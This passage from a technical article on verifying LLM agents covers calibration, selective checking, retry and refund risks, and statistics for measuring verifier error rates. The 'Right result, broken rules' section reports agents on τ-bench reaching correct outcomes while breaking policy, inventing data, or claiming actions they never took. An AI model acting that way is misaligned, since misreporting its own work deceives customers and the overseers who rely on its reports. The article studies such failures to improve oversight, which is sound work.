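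This method needs accurate probabilities. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) describes a way to obtain them for agents that diagnose patients. A model compares each step of the agent's work with clinical guidelines. A program combines the ratings, giving more weight to recent steps, and converts the total into a probability using a formula fitted to 100 labelled episodes. If the result is too uncertain, the verifier consults one more guideline and compares the agent's steps with guidelines for two competing diagnoses. The agent's diagnosis receives a lower score if the steps fit those guidelines equally well.

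The table shows the AUROC with three guidelines, with extra evidence for uncertain cases only, and with extra evidence for every case. The same model served as agent and verifier.

| Disease | Model | No extra evidence | Uncertain cases | Every case |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diverticulitis | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Cholecystitis | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| Pancreatitis | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.947 |
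| Diverticulitis | Qwen3-30B | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Cholecystitis | Qwen3-30B | 0.956 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Pancreatitis | Qwen3-30B | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.912 |

Using extra evidence only for uncertain cases produced between about a quarter and three-quarters of the improvement gained by using it for every case. The rest came from cases where the verifier was already confident, so confident mistakes limit how much can be gained by escalating only uncertain cases.

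Before the extra evidence was added, the probabilities also differed from the actual success rates by an average of 7 to 11 percentage points. An error that large matters at a strict threshold. If a result with a score of 0.91 is only 84% likely to be correct, its odds of being correct are about 5:1 instead of the 10:1 the threshold was meant to ensure. The test set also contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect diagnoses, so a hospital with a different mix would have to recalibrate.

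MemGuard gives some indirect support for escalation. Its verifier normally makes one assessment, but in uncertain cases it makes two more, one focused on evidence and one on risks. Without these extra assessments, the agent's success on later tasks fell by 1.8 to 2.8 points across four benchmarks with one model.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of running a cheap check first to single steps of a coding agent. A small model with 4 billion parameters scores each action before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model chooses one. This method changes the work, so it is not a read-only verifier, but it shows how much can be saved by proposing alternatives only when a score is low. The table covers 500 programming tasks, with costs relative to the unchecked agent.

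| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek V4 Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Small model checks doubtful steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Small model checks every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Agent's own model checks every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Agent's own model picks from three attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |

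The selective version compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. With MiniMax, each additional solved task cost about as much as five ordinary runs, versus about 135 when the small model checked every step. The gain in solved tasks is less certain than the saving, because the gain is under two points and results varied by about a point between runs. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold for MiniMax using 202 tasks from the same benchmark and treated the small model's cost as zero.

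Checking more steps can make the agent's work worse. The agent solved 68.5% of the 202 tasks without checks, 72.3% when one version of the small model intervened at 0.5% of steps, and 67.2% when that version intervened at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that training on very different actions did not prepare the model to choose between similar ones.

Checks could in principle make up for their overhead by keeping the agent from taking unnecessary steps. Zou and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of steps breaks even if runs become 3% shorter when a free small model does the checking, or 9% shorter when the agent's own model does it. Checking every step would require reductions of 42% and 66%, respectively. The largest reduction they observed was 19%.

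### What follows a rejection

A rejected result still needs a decision, and the verifier does not know whether it has caught a mistake or withheld correct work. Each possible next step has a different price in the two cases:

| Next step | The result was invalid | The result was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | The task remains undone and wrong changes may remain | The customer may repeat a request that is already complete |
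| Human review | Staff time and the cost of a repair | Staff time and a delay |
| Retry | Another run, which may also fail | Another run and possibly a second payment |
| Reversal | The cost of undoing the change and redoing the task | The same cost, for work that was right |

Abandonment is the case behind the $0.67 loss, because the withheld result loses its full value. Human review can recover most of that value, but someone has to look at every rejection. If reviewing a case costs $h$ and the delay to a correct result costs $d$, the retail verifier pays when

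$$83L > 99h + 16d,$$

where $L$ is now the full loss from a false pass and any repair costs are extra. Even if delays cost nothing, a false pass has to cost about 1.2 times as much as a review. With a $2 false pass, the review must cost less than $1.68. At a staff cost of $50 an hour, that allows two minutes to read the conversation, check the order and decide.

Retrying is much cheaper, since a run of the plain agent on the retail tasks cost an average of 1.4 cents. But the first attempt's changes are still in place, so a retry may repeat them. If each task were a $100 refund and nothing prevented a second payment, retrying after a correct first attempt would pay the refund twice. Sixteen of the 99 rejected retail results were correct, so blind retries would pay out an average of $16 in duplicate refunds per rejection, about a thousand times the cost of the run. With the 90% agent, where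 72% of rejections are wrong, the average would be $72.

Retrying an invalid episode can also pay a refund twice if the agent paid it before failing at a later step, so the retry should begin by reading the current state. As a second safeguard, the payment system can give each refund a fixed reference number and refuse to pay the same refund number twice. This works only if the agent reuses the number from the first attempt.

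Retries also give invalid work another chance to pass. This example uses an agent with a 40% success rate and the retail verifier's error rates, and assumes that each retry starts from a clean state with the same chance of success. After one attempt, 33 of 100 tasks end in a correct release and 24 in a false pass. If every rejected task gets one retry, those totals rise to 47 and 34. With unlimited retries, every task eventually produces an accepted result, and 42% of the accepted results are false passes. Limiting retries reduces the number of false passes.

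Reversal works well when the agent produces drafts or files. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues) uses it to save time in workflows made of several model calls. It places verifiers only after steps where errors are likely and damaging, and lets the next steps begin while a verifier is still working. If the check fails, the program returns to the last verified output. Overlapping the work in this way reduced running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each verdict, and the method of choosing verifiers lowered verification costs by 26.0% compared with a search-based method. The approach is unsafe for a refund or an email, which may leave the system before the verdict arrives.

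### Checks before the action

Checking each action before it happens can avoid having to reverse it later. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared a plain agent with one that had a planner and a verifier, both running on the agent's own model. When the verifier rejects an action, the agent is told why and can try again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal goes through anyway. Another version also gives the verifier the shop's or airline's rules.

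| Model and tasks | Success: plain | Success: planner and verifier | Success: verifier also has rules | Token use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 25.3% | 23.3% | 2.7–2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.0–2.2× |

Success rates barely changed, while token use at least doubled. The planner accounts for some of the extra tokens, but Sah and colleagues did not test it without the verifier, so the verifier's share is unknown.

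The checks also did little to produce successes that followed the rules. Such successes made up at most 5.3% of episodes in any version. Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking actions on retail tasks, yet nearly all of the model's successes still included a violation. The verifier and the program that later audited the episodes probably applied different standards.

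Across all of Sah and colleagues' runs with a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes without a rejection or a tool error and 18.7% of those with only rejections, a difference of less than three points. Sah and colleagues conclude that agents recover badly from a rejection, because only 6% to 26% of episodes with an intervention succeeded, but agents rarely succeeded without a rejection either. Episodes with both rejections and tool errors succeeded only 7.7% of the time, though harder tasks may cause more of both.

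Repeated rejections were a worse sign. In 28 episodes, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those episodes succeeded. Passing the case to a person after a second identical rejection would probably lose few successes.

A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), rates the certainty of this study's main finding as very low because no independent team has replicated it. Larger models may also recover better. For now, the case for checking before an action is clearest when the company cannot undo that action. A lamp exchange needs many reads but only one write, so a shop could run one check just before filing the exchange instead of checking every step.

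## How to measure a verifier

Whether a verifier is worth using, and at what threshold, depends on its catch rate and its wrongful withholding rate. Both rates change with the agent, the tasks and the prompt, so a company cannot copy them from a published study. It has to estimate them from its own episodes, usually with fewer labels than it would like and some that are wrong.

### Sampling and labelling

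A sound measurement has five steps:

1. Draw episodes at random from the agents and tasks that the verifier will face.
2. Have people label each whole episode as correct or invalid before they see the verdict. People who have read a verdict tend to move towards it, as Rosset and colleagues' annotators did.
3. Run the verifier with the model, prompt, evidence and threshold it will have in use.
4. Count acceptances, rejections and missing verdicts, separately for correct and invalid episodes.
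5. Report these counts for each agent and each task as well as in total.

Missing verdicts outnumbered wrong ones in *TeamBench*. They should be reported in a separate column because they rarely occur at random. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had models judge whether coding agents' patches resolved real software issues. The first 15 failed requests to one judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came from nine issues. Dropping such cases changes the mix of tasks. Li counts a verdict that is still unreadable after one repeat as a rejection, then checks whether excluding it changes the result.

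The catch rate takes more work to measure when the agent is good, because failures are rare and the ones the verifier misses are mixed in with many correct episodes. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its work right, and a verifier catches 75% of invalid episodes and withholds 15% of correct ones. In 2,000 episodes, the agent fails 200 times. The verifier rejects 150 of those failures, along with 270 correct episodes, and the other 50 failures are among the 1,580 episodes it accepts.

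Labelling all 420 rejections but only a random 300 of the acceptances saves a lot of work. The 300 would contain about nine failures, which scales up to 47 missed failures among all acceptances and a catch rate of 76%. But sampling error alone could put the true number of missed failures anywhere from about 25 to 89, and the catch rate between 63% and 86%. Using the 150 catches and nine misses without scaling would overstate the catch rate at 94%.

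### Intervals for small counts

The Wilson interval gives a range for a rate measured on few episodes. If the verifier rejects a share $\hat p$ of $n$ episodes, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96.$$

Wilson's formula gives sensible intervals for rates at or near 0% or 100%, where the simpler "plus or minus two standard errors" fails. If a verifier rejects none of 98 correct episodes, the simpler formula gives a range of exactly zero to zero. The intervals below apply Wilson's formula to published counts and are not the studies' own.

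| Measurement | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight-message check, retail: caught | 83 of 137 | 61% | 52–68% |
| Eight-message check, retail: wrongly withheld | 16 of 92 | 17% | 11–26% |
| Eight-message check, airline: caught | 25 of 41 | 61% | 46–74% |
| Eight-message check, airline: wrongly withheld | 7 of 17 | 41% | 22–64% |
| Claude Haiku checking its own retail work: caught | 6 of 6 | 100% | 61–100% |
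| Claude Haiku 4.5 in *TeamBench*: wrongly rejected | 0 of 98 | 0% | 0–4% |

The retail interval is wide enough to affect decisions. The check's benefit equalled its harm when a false pass was 0.19 times as harmful as a withheld success. That figure would be 0.12 at a withholding rate of 11% and 0.29 at a rate of 26%. To estimate a withholding rate of about 17% to within five percentage points, a company needs roughly 220 episodes labelled as correct.

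### Few tasks, many runs

Wilson's formula treats every episode as independent evidence, but the retail episodes were repeated runs of only 16 tasks. The verifier may reject correct work in every run of a task if the customer's wording in that task misleads it. The 92 correct episodes therefore provide less information than correct episodes from 92 different tasks would.

A rough correction divides the number of episodes by

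$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of episodes per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. With 92 correct episodes spread evenly over 16 tasks and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is about 2.4. The 92 episodes are then worth about 38 independent ones, and the interval for wrongful withholding widens from 11–26% to about 9–32%.

Resampling whole tasks avoids having to guess the correlation:

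1. Draw 16 tasks at random from the 16, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every episode of each drawn task and recalculate the rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Zhang and colleagues used this method with 5,000 draws to compare prewritten plans with shuffled text. They found a gain in success of 7.2 points, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 13.4. They reported the verifier's rejections as plain counts, and calculating a clustered interval for the 17% would require the count for each task.

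The method needs a reasonable number of tasks. Redrawing the six airline tasks cannot show how the verifier would behave on a seventh, and with so few tasks the interval tends to be too narrow. More runs of the same six would not help much. For a fixed labelling budget, a company usually learns more from running 90 tasks once each than from running six tasks 15 times each.

Counting individual criteria can make a verifier's measured accuracy look more precise than it is. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, reports that its judge was right on 96.4% of 1,152 criterion verdicts. Wilson's formula would give a range of only 95% to 97%. But all the verdicts came from 12 attempts, and one unusual workbook could affect dozens of them.

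### Wrong reference labels

A verifier's correct verdict can be scored as wrong if the answer key has errors. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited the tasks in τ-bench and gives two examples of faulty answers. In a retail task, the shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the product, but the answer key exchanges an item for itself. In an airline task, the key gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows one only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither.

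An agent that follows the airline's policy sends no certificate, but the benchmark marks it as wrong. A verifier that correctly accepts its work therefore appears to have missed a failure, and one that correctly rejects an episode in which the agent sends the certificate appears to have withheld correct work.

Such faults are common in the airline tasks. The *Benchmark* page for the original set on HAL, Princeton's leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. These include wrong passenger details, answers that break the airline's own policy, ambiguous requests and flights whose dates have passed. Sierra credits many of its later corrections to outside audits, especially Amazon's audit of τ²-bench. Some of the seven rejections counted as wrongful in the airline pilot may therefore have been correct.

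The obvious remedy is to recheck the episodes on which the verifier and the labels disagree, but this can flatter the verifier. In the invented batch from the first section, suppose reviewers recheck the nine rejected episodes that were labelled correct and find that four were really invalid. Then suppose they also recheck the 51 correct episodes that the verifier accepted, and find six more invalid ones:

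| Labels | Catch rate | Wrongly withheld |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 30 of 40 (75%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| After rechecking the nine disputed rejections | 34 of 44 (77%) | 5 of 56 (9%) |
| After also rechecking the 51 acceptances | 34 of 50 (68%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The catch rate looks better after the first recheck than it did under the original labels, but the second recheck shows that it is worse. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, has this limitation because its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and got marked wrong. The overall error rate of the labels therefore remains unknown. Measuring that rate requires a random sample that includes episodes on which everyone agrees.

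Label quality also varies widely between collections. For *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 agent transcripts marked safe or unsafe, five of its developers reread every transcript and changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels, but they made 165 changes to the more detailed labels, such as the type of failure. Because they were reviewing existing labels, they may have accepted some that a fresh reader would have questioned.

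### Tests against maintainers

Even a test that works as designed may check less than the user needs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by five models. The patches addressed issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores patches by running each project's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

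For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 original human patches that the projects had merged years before. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divides the models' approval rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, roughly half of the test-passing patches would still not be merged. The published averages imply an approval rate of about 37% for test-passing patches before the adjustment and 55% after it.

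Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and the tests missed these failures. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. This second group counts as invalid if the verifier is meant to identify patches that are ready to merge, but not if the developer only wants the bug fixed.

The tests seldom rejected valid patches. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one of those issues.

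The 68% has a Wilson interval of 54% to 80%. METR left this uncertainty out of its intervals and treated patches for the same issue as independent. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents had no chance to respond to a review, as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of acceptable patches may be higher now.

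The human patches show how noisy labels limit any measurement. Suppose 50 of 100 patches are acceptable, and reviewers reject every bad patch but also 32% of the acceptable ones, so they label 66 patches as invalid. A perfect verifier rejects the 50 bad ones and accepts the other 16, so its measured catch rate is only 76%. Having two people label each episode independently shows how much of a verifier's apparent error could come from the labels.

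### Right result, broken rules

An agent can also reach the right database state by breaking the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a "corrupt success". The study ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 check each successful episode for six kinds of fault: actions that broke the policy, false statements about the policy, invented data, claims of actions that the agent had not taken, disregard for the customer's wishes, and unanswered questions. A single fault disqualified an episode.

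| Model | Retail: success | Retail: success without violations | Airline: success | Airline: success without violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark, but lower once violations were counted.

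Cao and colleagues then read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. This supports the judge's flags, but they did not do the same for the successes it had passed, so the judge could have missed other corrupt ones. The rule is also severe, since it treats a misstatement about baggage like an unauthorised refund.

The same rejection by a verifier can count as correct or wrong depending on the reference. Suppose a verifier rejects all failures and all corrupt successes, which reach the right result but violate procedure, and nothing else. It makes no errors if the reference covers both procedure and result, but if the reference is the database check alone, it wrongly withholds 27% of GPT-5's correct episodes on airline tasks and 78% of Mistral's. Li found a real case on τ-bench, where one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents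 because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark does not score.

A company can avoid the confusion by giving each episode two labels, one for the result and one for the procedure, and reporting the verifier's errors against each. Reading the episodes to label the procedure may also expose flaws in the result labels. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out. Some of these episodes counted as successes by accident.

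### Correcting the pass rate

Once a developer knows a verifier's two error rates, the pass rate can give an estimate of how often an agent really succeeds. For an agent with true success rate $p$, a verifier with catch rate $c$ and wrongful withholding rate $w$ has the pass rate given in the first section:

$$a=p(1-w)+(1-p)(1-c)=(1-c)+(c-w)\,p.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{a-(1-c)}{c-w}.$$

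This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. METR's division by 0.68 is the special case in which the reviewers reject every bad patch ($c=1$) and 32% of good ones ($w=0.32$).

Suppose the verifier with $c=0.75$ and $w=0.15$ accepts 350 of a new agent's 500 episodes, or 70%. The estimated success rate is

$$p=\frac{0.70-0.25}{0.75-0.15}=0.75.$$

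If the two error rates were known exactly, the 95% interval would be about 7 points either way. If they came from 40 invalid and 60 correct episodes, their own uncertainty enters through

$$\text{Var}(p)\approx\frac{\text{Var}(a)+(1-p)^2\,\text{Var}(c)+p^2\,\text{Var}(w)}{(c-w)^2},$$

and the margin grows to about 14 points. Running thousands more unlabelled episodes would shrink only the first term.

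The correction becomes unstable when $c-w$ is small, because every error in the numerator is divided by it. In *TeamBench*, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 77.0% of failing work and 81.4% of valid work when it gave a verdict, a gap of only 4.4 points. The same four pass rates lead to very different estimates with the two verifiers:

| Pass rate | Estimate with $c=0.75$, $w=0.15$ | Estimate with Gemini's rates |
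|---:|---:|---:|
| 77% | 87% | 0% |
| 79% | 90% | 45% |
| 81% | 93% | 91% |
| 83% | 97% | 136% |

A success rate of 136% is impossible, so an estimate that high means that the verifier barely distinguishes success from failure or that its error rates have changed. Capping the estimate at 100% would hide the problem.

Changed error rates are the more common danger, because developers often want to measure a new agent with the verifier's error rates on the old one. Suppose the old agent succeeds 70% of the time and the new one 75%. The new agent's failures are more convincing, so the verifier catches 65% of them instead of 75%. The share of work the verifier passes rises from 67% to 72.5%, which is close to the true improvement of five points. Correcting both figures with the old error rates gives 70% and 79.2%, an improvement of 9.2 points, which is less accurate than the uncorrected difference.

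Li measured this on 20 pairs of successive configurations of a coding agent, with three judges and 250 issues. The judges' uncorrected pass rates gave an average error of 3.8 points in the difference between two versions. Correcting the new version's pass rate with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. Part of the increase is sampling noise, which the division in the correction also magnifies. When Li resampled the tasks, 24.6% of the draws gave no usable result because at least one judge had accepted an old version's failed patches as often as its good ones.

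In a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent on the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches more often when the configuration was more capable (average rank correlation 0.94). Both experiments used the projects' own tests as the reference for correctness, but METR's maintainers found those tests too lenient, and human review of Li's patches is still to come. Li recommends labelling current work from both versions of an agent on the same tasks. Once those labels exist, the judges' verdicts add little. With 80 labelled tasks, including the verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%.

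### From single criteria to whole episodes

Many studies validate a judge on individual criteria and then use it to pass or fail whole episodes. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. A GPT-6.1 Sol judge grades 90 of the tasks. Tasks have a median of 7.5 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

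Annotators graded a sample of 290 of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts, and 278 received a clear label. The judge agreed with 250 of those labels (89.9%). At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would grade every criterion correctly in only 47% of attempts with seven criteria and 43% of attempts with eight.

The judge may still be wrong about fewer than half the attempts, because an attempt that breaks two rules fails even if the judge notices only one. The effect depends on the type of error. The sampling matters again too, because Koc and colleagues sampled partly by verdict, so "fail" verdicts make up 29% of the sample. Annotators confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 "pass" verdicts and 64 of its 80 "fail" verdicts.

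Safety criteria, which make up about half of the criteria, failed 6% of the time. Suppose that in ordinary use the judge fails 10% of all criteria. In 1,000 decisions, it would pass about 55 criteria that people would fail and fail 20 that people would pass. Agreement would be 92.5%, higher than in the sample, but the judge would catch only 59% of the criteria that people would fail and would wrongly fail 2.3% of the others.

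If errors are independent across eight criteria, a judge with these rates would withhold 17% of fully correct attempts and pass 34% of attempts with exactly one unmet criterion. Because every criterion must pass, the judge can withhold correct work by wrongly failing any of the eight, but it can catch a single fault only by correctly failing the one unmet criterion.

Independence is a strong assumption, and whole-task agreement can be high on other benchmarks. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents that adapt to a user's preferences. In 100 episodes, its judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria and 97.0% of whole tasks. Errors on individual criteria don't change the final verdict when they occur in episodes that fail anyway.

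Matching totals are weaker evidence than agreement on individual decisions, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge and people disagreed on 3.6% of 941 decisions. In one setting, both found that 28.0% of tasks met every requirement.

Koc and colleagues did not collect human verdicts on whole attempts, so the automated judge's error rates at that level are unknown. In a separate test, they sent each of 40 unchanged attempts to the judge repeatedly, and six (15%, 95% Wilson interval 7% to 29%) received both a pass and a fail.

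A pass or fail grade can also be a poor measure of how useful the work was. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the required source files, and they received the same grade as a recommendation for a restaurant closed that evening. People who label whole attempts could record such omissions separately from wrong results, and note how much they had to correct before they could use each attempt.
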